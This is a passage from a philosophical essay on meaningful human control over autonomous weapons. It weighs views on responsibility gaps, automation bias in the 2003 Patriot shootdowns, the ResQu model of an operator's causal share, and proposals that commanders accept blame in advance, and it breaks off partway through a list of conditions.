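When the farmland contains only enemy tanks, the signals that the anti-tank weapon detects coincide closely with the commander's reasons for attacking. If a combine harvester is there too, there is an overwhelming reason not to attack, but the weapon attacks anyway. It also attacks a tank whose crew are standing beside it with their hands up, or one that has halted with its engine running outside an occupied farmhouse, because neither circumstance changes what its sensors measure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the condition because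 they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and adjust too little to the moral features of their surroundings.

Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the system's actions to the proper moral understanding of at least one relevant person, who grasps both what the machine can do and what is at stake. Suppose a tester at the factory knows the weapon confuses harvesters with tanks, and a captain at the front knows the harvest has begun but has never seen the test report. Together they know enough to foresee a farmer's death, but neither can foresee it alone, so the condition fails. It is met once the captain reads the report and understands what it means for the people in the fields.

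A captain who reads the report and launches at noon anyway also meets the tracing condition. The condition ensures that someone can answer for the attack, which Sparrow said no one could do, but it does not ensure that the attack is careful.

Neither condition explicitly requires anyone to be present during the attack. But tracking gives a reason to keep a person involved, because the system that must respond to reasons can include people as well as hardware. An operator watching through the weapon's camera may notice the driver in the harvester's cab and call off the strike. The weapon and the operator together then respond to a fact that the weapon alone would miss. How much this helps depends on whether operators notice such things and act on them in time.

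### Missile defences and thermostats

Wood accepts that weapons need meaningful human control but denies that anyone has to exercise it during the attack. His own conditions concern what people settle before launch. He makes two objections to requiring control during the attack.

Wood first points out that a rule requiring human control over each attack would prohibit many of the missile defences that few people object to, because they fire too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The rule might even prohibit some weapons with no autonomy. A rocket that scatters dozens of small warheads makes dozens of strikes, and whoever fires it cannot know exactly what each one will hit. Wood calls this version of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise". The phrase is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which openly asked for a ban, but his point about existing defences does not depend on it.

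The best reply is to ask why control over each attack matters. The Red Cross points out that a person's status can change in moments, which is a reason for someone to judge the situation at the time. But an incoming missile cannot surrender, and over open water there is usually nobody near it to protect, so deciding in advance to shoot down everything that flies like a missile loses very little. That decision is also narrow for the Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, the Goalkeeper. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that operators set limits on the speed and angle of approach of anything the gun may engage. A rule could exempt such weapons on principle while still covering one that hunts people or vehicles across farmland. The exemption would still carry a risk because, as Schraagen notes, these guns will also destroy a friendly object that fits the profile.

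The effect of the per-attack rule also depends on what counts as an attack. Wood observes that in law the word can refer to a larger concerted effort as well as a single strike. If so, a commander who sends the anti-tank weapon to search one field for half an hour might be said to control one individual attack, even if the weapon destroys three tanks. The rule would then be much less restrictive than Wood fears, but it would also protect the farmer much less, unless its supporters can say how large an attack may become before one decision no longer controls it.

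Wood's second objection is that control does not require tracking. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting. The colleague's condition is a moral reason for a warmer room, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. In a second version, the thermostat learns to estimate how warm Wood feels, and because he is wearing a thick sweater, it cools the room just as the colleague arrives. Wood adds that he can change the settings only early in the morning. He argues that the thermostat is still under his control, and that if the colleague falls ill, he is at fault for forgetting about the colleague.

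This shows that a person can control a device, and be to blame for what it does, without the device responding to moral reasons. But in Wood's example, the owner already knew the decisive fact when he set the dial. Suppose instead that the colleague arrives unannounced at eleven, when the settings are locked. Wood has forgotten nothing, but the machine keeps cooling the room. He can still open a window or lend the colleague his sweater. If a weapon cannot be recalled, though, nobody can call off the attack when a farmer drives into the field ten minutes after launch. Defenders of tracking worry about this kind of case, where the reason to stop appears too late for the person to act on it and the machine does not respond to it. They can accept Wood's use of the word "control" and still deny that this much control is enough for killing.

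People have a legal duty to call off a mistaken attack, even though, as Wood says, the law does not require weapons to reason about morality. How far a supervisor could carry out that duty is partly an empirical question.

### The Patriot shootings and automation bias

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the Tornado's two crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the British government published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and that the soldiers had trained to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. It also found that the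 aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a battery facing a barrage of missiles. But in 2003 Iraq fired only a few ballistic missiles, while many friendly aircraft were flying overhead, so even a rare classification error was likely to kill someone on the same side.

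Both batteries had people supervising them. In the Tornado case, the human decision was the last safeguard. It failed because almost everything the crew knew about the object on the screen came from the software they were supposed to be checking. They also had good reason to hurry, since a real missile of that kind would have killed them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it properly. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students carried out a simulated flying task using instruments that were always accurate. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event that the instruments showed, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those working without it. When the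 aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) studied the problem in a setting closer to war. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and each participant had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell well below that of their first answers.

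Training may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course in using AI to diagnose six written cases with a language model's advice. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. How much people know about AI may also matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

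None of these participants was a soldier protecting a unit under fire, and nobody died when they were wrong. Random advice is also a harsh test, because no army would knowingly field a weapon that identifies targets at random. But the experiments do show that an operator's agreement with a machine is weak evidence that the machine is right, especially if the operator has no other information.

People also make fatal or nearly fatal mistakes without any machine to mislead them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that software able to flag contradictions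 between his sources might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a human to decide in close combat, where telling a fighter from a bystander means reading intent and context. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which shows that human control can provide someone who accepts responsibility, though his error does not show that a human decides better.

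### Measuring the operator's share

If an operator nearly always does what the machine recommends, it is natural to ask how much the operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on it. Let Y be the machine's verdict on an object, "target" or "not a target", and let Z be what finally happens to the object, attack or no attack. The human's causal share is then

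Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether an object will be attacked before the machine's verdict is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. In the model, only the operator's decisions can account for the remaining uncertainty. The share is 0 if the machine's verdict completely determines whether the object is attacked, and 1 if the verdict makes no difference.

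Suppose that the anti-tank weapon examines 100 objects and labels 20 of them as targets. An operator, who must approve each attack, blocks two because she can see that they are harvesters and approves the other 18. She never attacks anything the machine has passed over. Since 18 of the 100 objects are attacked, the uncertainty about whether an object is attacked, H(Z), is 0.68 bits. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's label is known. The 80 objects the machine rejected add nothing to it, because none of them is attacked. Each of the 20 flagged objects has a one in ten chance of being vetoed, which gives an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. These make up 20 per cent of all the objects, so H(Z|Y) is 0.2 × 0.47, or 0.094 bits. Her share is 0.094 divided by 0.68, or about 14 per cent.

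Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share for an idealised weapon, assuming that one object in five is a real target and that she weighs the machine's classification against her own observations perfectly rationally. Her share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is three times as good. When the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because she has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

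The imagined operator makes no psychological errors, so these results do not measure automation bias. She defers to the better machine because doing so is sensible. Douer and Meyer conclude that just requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that it may expose an operator to blame for outcomes she barely influenced. Within the model, it hardly matters whether she has to press a button to permit an attack or to prevent one, because she has the same information either way. But the model leaves out time. When she has only a few seconds, the difference is large, because hesitating stops an attack that needs her permission but allows one that goes ahead unless she prevents it.

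The operator's share rises if her priorities differ from the designers'. When the machine was three times as good as the operator, a large enough difference in how readily she and the designers would classify an object as a target raised her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An operator who cares far more than the designers did about sparing farmers will overrule the machine more often, even if it identifies targets more accurately than she does.

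Some experimental evidence supports the measure. In two laboratory studies published in 2021 as *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, the predicted shares correlated strongly with what participants did and with how responsible they felt. The one consistent departure from the predictions was that participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

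A causal share is still a poor guide to blame. In the worked case, the operator saved two drivers and her share was 14 per cent. It would have been the same if she had mistakenly blocked attacks on two real tanks instead. If there had been no harvesters, she could have checked all 20 targets carefully, approved every attack and had a share of zero, even though she was ready to stop any of them. The calculation also starts only after the weapon has detected something, so it leaves out the commander's choice of field and hour, which may have done more than anyone else's actions to determine whether a farmer dies.

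### Approving advice that nobody can check

A person with time to think, full authority and no bias might still be unable to judge what a machine recommends. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, illustrates this problem with a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their 2016 match. The move shocked expert commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would have chosen it once in 10,000 times. The move probably won AlphaGo the game. Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance", and he expects software that advises military headquarters to have it too.

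He imagines a system that recommends sending a battle tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry. The software may have calculated that there are almost no enemy foot soldiers nearby and that only a tank can reach a vital bridge in time. But the commander cannot see this reasoning, and the plan looks dangerous by the accepted principles of her profession. If she rejects every plan that looks wrong to her, she loses the advantage the system was bought to provide. To accept one, she can rely only on the system's general record, which the people who tested and authorised it were responsible for establishing.

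Simpson concludes that a commander who uses the system as directed is not to blame if the plan turns out badly, even though she was in the loop and gave the order. He thinks this also holds when the system's recommendation is unsurprising, and that she deserves no praise for successful recommendations either. In his view someone is always responsible, usually the body that authorised the system, but an innocent person can die without anyone being blameworthy.

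Speed can have the same effect. Simpson describes a future ship's gun that must hit 1,000 small drones within five seconds, at ranges of 500 metres or less, and fires only while a sailor holds down a button. The sailor is in the loop for every shot, but nobody could reasonably hold her liable for the 640th. Simpson thinks an armed force that put her there to take the blame would be exploiting her.

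The sailor's case is convincing because the only thing she could have done differently was let go. The commander's case is weaker when civilians are at risk. She may be unable to tell why a plan is clever, but she can see on a map that it sends the anti-tank weapon over fields where people are bringing in the harvest. The system's good record does not relieve her of the proportionality rule either. She must still weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage she expects, and she cannot do that if she cannot say what the advantage is. If nine in ten of the system's earlier plans succeeded, she knows how useful its advice is on average, but not what this attack would gain that could justify the risk to the people in the fields.

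## The case that control before launch is enough

An operator supervising an attack may have only seconds to act and no information beyond what the weapon supplies. The commander who plans the attack usually has more time and more people to ask. Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), and Wood argue that the decisions a commander makes while planning can give her enough control over an autonomous weapon, even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. Himmelreich focuses mainly on whether she can be responsible for what happens. Wood says more about what she must do before launch.

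### Controlling a risk without controlling the strike

Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that a commander does not control the weapon's choices. Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and then asks what control is. Under his definition, which he calls robust tracking control, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order she can give, such that
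2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

In "robust tracking control", "tracking" means that the outcome follows the order. An order that only makes an outcome more likely does not control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used "tracking" to mean that the weapon responds to moral reasons, which robust tracking control does not require.

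Suppose a commander could send the anti-tank weapon over the same field on ten very similar nights. On four nights it destroys the leading tank, on five it destroys a different one, and on one it finds nothing. She controls whether an armed weapon searches the field and may destroy something there, though not whether it destroys the leading tank, or any tank at all. The weapon makes that search on all ten nights if she gives the order and on none if she withholds it.

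Himmelreich calls the destruction of one particular tank a particular outcome, and the whole range of possible results a probabilistic outcome. He applies the distinction to his own version of the surrendering soldiers case, in which a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. Some enemy soldiers signal that they want to surrender, but the drone misclassifies them as legitimate targets and bombs them. In similar situations it would have classified them correctly or attacked something else, so the commander did not control the bombing of these soldiers. But she controlled whether anyone in the region faced the risk of such a mistake, and Himmelreich holds her responsible for taking that risk.

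Himmelreich supports this with two cases. In the first, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. He cannot control which of them dies, but that does not excuse him. The killer wants someone dead, though, while the drone's commander wanted the opposite of what happened. So in the second case, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but people can fairly ask him why he took the risk. Himmelreich's notion of responsibility includes being answerable in this way, which may involve owing an apology as well as an explanation. The commander is also to blame if he was reckless or negligent, which depends on the evidence available to him and the duties of his role.

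A responsibility gap seems to remain, by Himmelreich's own definition, if the drone's commander is responsible only for the risk, because no one is then responsible for the bombing as a human pilot would have been. Himmelreich replies that people have a clear intuition that she is responsible, but not about exactly what she is responsible for. A sentence such as "the killer is responsible for the captive's death" may be true simply because he controlled the risk. This reply is convincing for the captives, since one of them was certain to die, but less so for a patrol that will usually harm nobody who has surrendered.

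Himmelreich acknowledges alternatives to his view. Three claims cannot all be true: that the commander did not control the bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for the bombing. He rejects the third. Other philosophers keep it and either adopt a weaker definition of control or accept that luck can affect what a person is responsible for. Many people already hold a drunk driver who hits a child responsible for more than an equally drunk driver who doesn't. On all these views, the commander is responsible for something, whether it is a death or risking someone's life. The difference affects how harshly others may judge her but hardly changes what she ought to do before launching.

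### Knowledge and choice

Himmelreich's argument needs the knowledge condition, although he sets it aside for most of his article. He describes the outcome under the commander's control as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", and adds that the weapon is deployed in both cases. Anything that happens after a launch fits this description, so controlling the outcome is little more than controlling the launch, and Sparrow never denied that a commander controls the launch. That control makes the commander answerable for a farmer's death only if she knew, or could have known, that such a death was a realistic possibility. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count.

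He argues briefly that commanders will usually meet the knowledge condition. No human or machine is perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, which he calls "trivial enough for anyone to foresee". Armies also test new weapons and can be expected to tell commanders how often the weapons malfunction. He applies the same reasoning to a weapon that attacks prisoners for reasons of its own, since a commander can foresee that a weapon may go wrong without foreseeing why.

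Something may go wrong with any weapon, though, so knowing this does not distinguish a commander who launches over fields full of workers at harvest time from one who launches over empty fields in midwinter. Himmelreich suggests that the foresight required increases with the stakes and the duties of the role, but says that working out this standard would take another paper.

Sparrow is closer to this position than his conclusion suggests. In a passage that Himmelreich quotes, he accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict, using it is like using long-range artillery, and the commanding officer remains responsible. Sparrow and Himmelreich therefore disagree mainly about weapons that choose for reasons of their own, which no known weapon does.

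Himmelreich also restricts his claim to commanders who have an actual choice between launching, which risks harm, and holding back, which does not. That excludes the commander who has an hour to stop the tanks from reaching a town, because people may die whichever she chooses. The obvious way to extend the account is to take each risk separately. She controls the risk that the weapon poses to the farmers, because she can remove it by holding back, so she must be able to explain why she accepted it. Her explanation will be that the danger to the town was greater, but a definition of control is not enough to judge whether that explanation is good enough.

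Himmelreich also makes the simplifying assumption that no two commanders have overlapping authority, which matters on a crowded front. Suppose a neighbouring unit would have sent an identical weapon over the same field anyway. The farmer would then have been in danger even without the first commander's order, so the definition does not show that either commander controlled the risk. Few people would accept this as an excuse. Himmelreich can reply that his definition gives only a sufficient condition for control, so an officer who does not meet it may have control in some other sense, but he does not say what that sense is.

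### Wood's conditions

Wood thinks that to have meaningful control over a weapon, a commander must understand it as well as launch it. In his view, she must know the weapon's limits, set operational constraints and targeting parameters, and be competent enough to foresee the range of possible results. He also rules out using weapons that keep learning in the field.

Wood argues that a weapon's limits rule out some of its uses, but not the weapon itself. A grenade cannot tell people apart, so a soldier has to decide before throwing one whether it is acceptable to use in a particular building. Wood would accept the anti-tank weapon where bulldozers are scarce, but probably not beside an active construction site. To make that judgement, the commander needs to know which civilian vehicles the weapon mistakes for tanks. She would not know to ask about the harvest if she were warned only that the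 weapon "may misidentify civilian vehicles".

Each operational constraint the commander sets, such as a search area that leaves out the farmyards, rules out some results whatever the software does. Wood compares autonomous weapons with others that strike out of the user's sight, such as anti-tank mines and long-range artillery, and says that precautions will probably have to increase with the distance and time between release and impact. If a reconnaissance drone finds the fields empty at eleven at night, the commander has good reason to think they will still be empty at half past, but much less reason to think they will be empty at six in the morning. If she can't look again, she should set a short timer.

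Targeting parameters can protect the farmer only if the weapon has a sensor that can tell a harvester from a tank, and Wood suggests adding a camera. He also suggests running several recognition programs at once, each able to block an attack, and loading a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never strike. How well these measures work depends on local conditions. Fog or smoke can block a camera's view, and an ordinary camera sees little at night, which is when Wood would prefer to launch. On soft ground, a moving tank may cause almost no vibration, so a weapon that requires a match on every sensor would attack nothing. The commander might then sensibly switch the vibration sensor off. She would lose little by doing so on this farmland, but elsewhere that sensor might be the only check that could prevent a mistaken attack.

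Competence means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee what it may do and to narrow those possibilities. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular person uses it. An officer who has trained with the anti-tank weapon for two months may be entitled to launch it over a field where a captain who received it that morning is not. Requiring this competence makes it harder for an army to hand out new weapons quickly.

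The last condition excludes weapons that learn during use. Wood says this follows from a crucial assumption, that humans have ultimate control over the programs their weapons run. Suppose the anti-tank weapon revised its description of a tank after every attack. Within a week, the test report and the commander's own experience might no longer match how the weapon behaved. It might have become better at avoiding harvesters, but she would have no way of knowing. This problem need not arise when engineers retrain the software at a factory, if someone tests the new version and tells her what has changed.

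Others have defended control before launch on different terms. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", contracts in which people would authorise a weapon's future actions beforehand. A directive that recorded the commander's settings and reasons would also help an investigator later, especially if the weapon leaves no log. Deveraux (2026) argues that humans always control lethal autonomous weapons, because humans design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Even the most careless commander has control in this sense, so it is too easy to meet to be a useful standard. Wood's standard is more useful because a commander can fail to meet it.

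### Who sets the rules, and who follows them

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh's 2016 article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. Welsh separates the policy loop, in which someone or something defines the rules a weapon will follow, from the firing loop, in which the weapon or its operator carries them out. The usual terms "in, on or off the loop" refer only to the firing loop. An anti-tank mine has no human in its firing loop, but people decided beforehand what would set it off. A machine that worked out for itself whom to fight, and where, would have no human in either loop.

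Wood concludes that meaningful control depends on the policy loop. Welsh's position is stricter. He would ban taking humans out of the policy loop, but thinks they should ideally be in both loops whenever the pace of battle permits. His exception for speed covers a Phalanx gun facing a missile, but not obviously tanks crossing farmland, which an operator with a working video link might have several minutes to examine. If the enemy is jamming that link, the commander has a better reason to rely on the policy loop alone, though Welsh does not discuss jamming as an exception. Welsh's distinction between the loops therefore supports Wood's claim that people can control a weapon through its rules, but not the further claim that this is enough when they could also supervise it.

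Image recognition makes it harder to say who set the rules. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking at the background, because wolves in its training photographs tended to stand on snow and dogs on grass. The researchers had picked the photographs to produce this fault, so the example shows that it can happen, not how often it does. A commander who sets a camera-equipped weapon to attack tanks chooses only the label "tank". The rule the weapon uses to identify one comes from its training, and possibly nobody has ever put it into words. She can still control where the weapon applies that rule. But her presence in the policy loop matters less than it would if she were setting the speed and angle at which a gun opens fire, and she depends more on whoever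 tested the weapon in places like the one where she plans to use it.

Wood adds his own distinction between "will-extending" systems, which carry out what the user has already decided, and "will-offloading" systems, which the user allows to decide for them. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to a human. The recommendation arrives before the human has thought about the matter, so it frames their later thinking, and people who trust the software more than themselves soon stop deciding anything. Wood says that not all such software has this effect, and that design and training make a difference.

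A person who approves every strike on a computer's advice may contribute less to the decision than a commander who plans one attack carefully and then cannot intervene, though the two are often ranked the other way. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the final say over each shot, but the software had already classified the target for them.

However, users can also offload their will before a launch. Suppose planning software proposes the search area, the hour and the confidence level, and the commander accepts all three without looking at the map. She has offloaded her will to the software before launching the weapon that was supposed to extend it. Wood can accept this, since he applies the label to any system to which people offload their will. The label then describes how people use a system much more than what type of system it is. A weapon extends the commander's will only if she has her own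 reasons for its settings.

Wood and Himmelreich disagree about what a commander is responsible for when the weapon does something the commander did not want. Wood imagines a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square. The soldier uses a weapon that sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks, and launches it at night as a precaution, but it still hits a bulldozer. Wood holds that the soldier controlled the weapon throughout, because he extended his will knowing that this could happen. Wood also says that users have authored every outcome they bring about through such systems, whereas Himmelreich would hold the soldier responsible only for the risk. But Wood accepts that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. He therefore needs a further argument to show that someone can have authored a result they neither wanted nor controlled,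 and his discussion of the will, which he describes as a brief first look, doesn't supply one.

### Control and gross negligence

A person can control a weapon and still use it terribly, as Wood says of the man who fires blindly into the air. So can a commander who understands the anti-tank weapon perfectly but sends it over fields at noon during the harvest. The Chasiv Yar drones, if their manufacturer's account is right, did what the people who launched them wanted. Proof that a commander had control may answer Sparrow, but it does not show that she acted responsibly.

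Wood says his article is not necessarily an argument for weapons that operate off the loop, and that circumstances will be the surest guide to when their use is permissible. He thinks the danger of an unpredictable weapon is more a breach of the rule of distinction than a loss of control, because the user may be unable to limit its effects as the law requires. The commander must therefore meet the legal duties as well as Wood's conditions.

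Wood's requirement of competence creates another problem. By his standard, a commander who has never opened the manual does not have meaningful control of the weapon. If responsibility requires that kind of control, her ignorance excuses her, which nobody wants. The best solution is to separate the control that responsibility requires from the care that a commander owes. Wood treats them as the same. She controlled the launch and could have read the manual first. That is enough to make her answerable for the result, and launching a weapon she did not understand was negligent. Wood's five conditions then describe the care she owes. They are more useful in that role because a commander can act on them.

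A commander can meet these conditions and still not know whether she has done enough. One commander might set the weapon to search an isolated field for half an hour, while another sets it to search for two hours beside a village. Both know the weapon's limits, have set constraints and parameters, and can foresee roughly what may happen. Wood can fairly reply that artillery officers have no formula for exactly how close to a village is too close either. For both artillery and autonomous weapons, the answer depends on what the attack is meant to achieve and what else could achieve it.

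He also assumes that armies and manufacturers act in good faith, reasoning that rules make no difference to people who intend to ignore them. This assumption reasonably excludes massacres from the discussion but not negligence, because an exhausted captain may intend to obey the law and still forget that the harvest has started. Wood's argument is therefore stronger for an army that gives its officers time to plan than for one that launches hundreds of drones a night.

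### Schwarz's objection

Wood compares autonomous weapons with thermostats, guns and grenades. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks such comparisons are a mistake. In her article on meaningful human control, she criticises the instrumental view of technology, according to which tools are neutral and serve their users' purposes. She argues that tools also shape those purposes and how their users reason about right and wrong.

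Schwarz's claim, applied to the farmland, would be that officers who plan with the anti-tank weapon every day come to think in search areas, signatures and confidence levels. In their plans, the farmer becomes part of a false-alarm rate. The commander would still make the decisions, but working with the weapon would have changed what she notices. Schwarz fears that people who work like this will lose their skill in moral judgement, as people lose other skills they no longer practise. She and Neil Renic make the same argument against Kevin Jon Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They grant that humans will always have some role in these systems, but expect that role to change in ways that make war less humane.

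Schwarz (2025) argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that the speed of military AI leaves no room for ethical deliberation, and that it represents people as objects, which dehumanises them and weakens restraint. Renic and Schwarz argue similarly in *Crimes of Dispassion* that systematic killing devalues its targets and degrades the moral agency of those who carry it out. Schwarz also insists that neither just war principles nor humanitarian law were ever meant as a checklist. This applies to Wood's conditions, which a headquarters could easily turn into a form that an officer fills in correctly every night without thinking about the people who might be targeted.

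Her September 2026 essay for Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin root meaning to pledge something in return. She takes it to describe a relation between people, in which everyone affected by an act of force counts as a human being and not as a data point. She observes that much current work on responsible military AI centres on legal compliance, and that what is lawful is not always ethical. She would rather ask whether present practice is leading to a more violent future.

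A commander cannot answer that question by inspecting a single launch. Suppose that an autonomous weapon is half as likely to kill a civilian as the piloted drone it replaces, but is so cheap and safe for its users that the army launches ten times as many. Expected civilian deaths would then be five times as high, even if every launch met all of Wood's conditions and every legal test. Wood's account concerns whether a commander controls a particular use of a weapon, so it does not address this increase. Whether armies would behave like this is an empirical question, and the total number of deaths would depend partly on how they used the extra attacks. If the attacks ended the war sooner, the total might fall.

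Schwarz is more confident about the effect on commanders than the evidence warrants. Her earlier article is mostly about systems in which software proposes a target and a human approves it within seconds. Research on automation bias supports her there, and Wood largely agrees with her, since these are his will-offloading systems. But a commander who plans an attack hours ahead has the time to deliberate that Schwarz says the machines take away. Schwarz also mentions post-traumatic stress among drone operators, which seems to conflict with the idea that killing through a screen comes to feel like nothing. It may also support her argument, because those operators often watch the people they kill, while a commander whose weapon sends back no video doesn't see them.

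Part of her objection does not depend on such evidence. Humans can show mercy when their orders do not call for it. A pilot who sees a frightened conscript climbing out of a broken-down tank may hold fire, even though the law might have allowed the shot. A commander who settles everything before launch cannot do this, because she does not know the conscript will be there and cannot write a setting for everyone she might have wanted to spare. Wood's defenders can reply that soldiers cannot count on mercy, and that people on the spot also kill out of fear and revenge. That is true, but it concerns which kind of attack does less harm overall, and it is still a loss if nobody present can relent.

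Schwarz recommends considering "maximally restrictive ideas about the use of violence". The best reply is that holding back can also do harm. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that refusing AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm, or protect friendly forces, may itself leave a commander with dirty hands. If the alternative to the anti-tank weapon is an artillery barrage across the same fields, the commander does the farmers little good by choosing the older method. Schwarz is right that counting the dead is not sufficient for an ethics of war, but a commander who did not count them at all would also be failing them.

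Schwarz also says that people involved in war should get used to thinking of humans as humans, not as objects on an interface. A commander can act on this without giving up the weapon. Before she draws the search area, she can look at pictures of the fields with people working in them and ask someone local who might be out that night. Afterwards she can find out who was there. If the weapon sends back no video, she will have to send someone to look.

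## The proposal that commanders accept responsibility in advance

Some philosophers propose that an officer or politician volunteer, before the launch, to take the blame for whatever follows, including results that nobody could foresee. They concede to Sparrow that nobody is responsible by default for what a truly independent weapon chooses. Himmelreich and Wood, by contrast, think that a commander who plans an attack is already responsible for something, whatever the weapon then does.

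### The blank check

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. They accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming the programmers, the machine or a commander who never agreed to take the blame. Sparrow had considered and rejected simply holding whoever uses the weapon responsible. Champagne and Tonkens think this becomes fair if the commander agrees to it ahead of time, knowing that the machine will make its own choices.

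The person who signs should have high standing, such as a president or a general. She would have to accept blame for the machines as a condition of holding office, and would get the prestige of the office in return. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, whose job includes answering for the officers' conduct even when nobody can show that the captain caused it. If the weapon bombed surrendering soldiers, as in Sparrow's example, she might lose her rank, pay a fine or go to prison. She would also get the credit if the weapon performed admirably.

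Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they hope their proposal would restrain their use. A leader who expects to be punished for what a weapon does has a strong reason to check how it behaves. Under the proposal, nobody should launch a weapon unless someone has agreed to accept responsibility for it. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept these terms, and think the answers might be enough to halt development.

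The captain is a weaker precedent than the proposal's supporters suppose. She can train and dismiss her officers, and if one of them murders a prisoner, a court can punish them both, because her responsibility is in addition to his. Whoever accepts responsibility for Sparrow's aircraft would have to bear all of it, including what Schieman calls the soldier's share.

### Nominal blame and scapegoats

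The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who published a rival version of the idea in 2022, object that blame of this kind is only nominal. It falls on someone more for the post she holds than for anything she intended, decided or did. A minister who resigns over an error by clerks she never met takes responsibility in this sense, and few people think worse of her character. But when the penalty is prison, someone who is only nominally to blame starts to look like a scapegoat.

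Champagne and Tonkens admit that they borrow the mechanism of scapegoating, but say they drop its arbitrariness. In a later article, *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot Harm* (2023), they sort the people who might be blamed by who proposes them and when. Someone others pick after the harm is a scapegoat, and someone others pick beforehand has been framed. A person who volunteers only afterwards is a martyr. They think only the person who volunteers beforehand can be justly blamed, because she could have refused, and the machine would then have stayed off.

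The later article also requires the signatory to be the person who activates the machine, whereas in the 2013 version it could be a general or president whose only link to the attack was the agreement. This change answers much of the objection that the blame is only nominal, because the signatory is now blamed for the results of her own decision. But it also brings the proposal close to Himmelreich's, under which she is responsible for the launch whether or not she signs anything.

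Their other reply is less convincing. They suggest that moral practices can adapt until people find this way of assigning blame natural. Yet in the same article they reject holding robots themselves accountable, partly because they think a society should not change its moral practices just to avoid an awkward problem.

### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard want the person who accepts responsibility to deserve it. They begin with four conditions that ordinarily have to hold before anyone can justly blame a person for an effect:

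1. Intention: she meant to bring it about.
2. Causation: her decision or action caused it.
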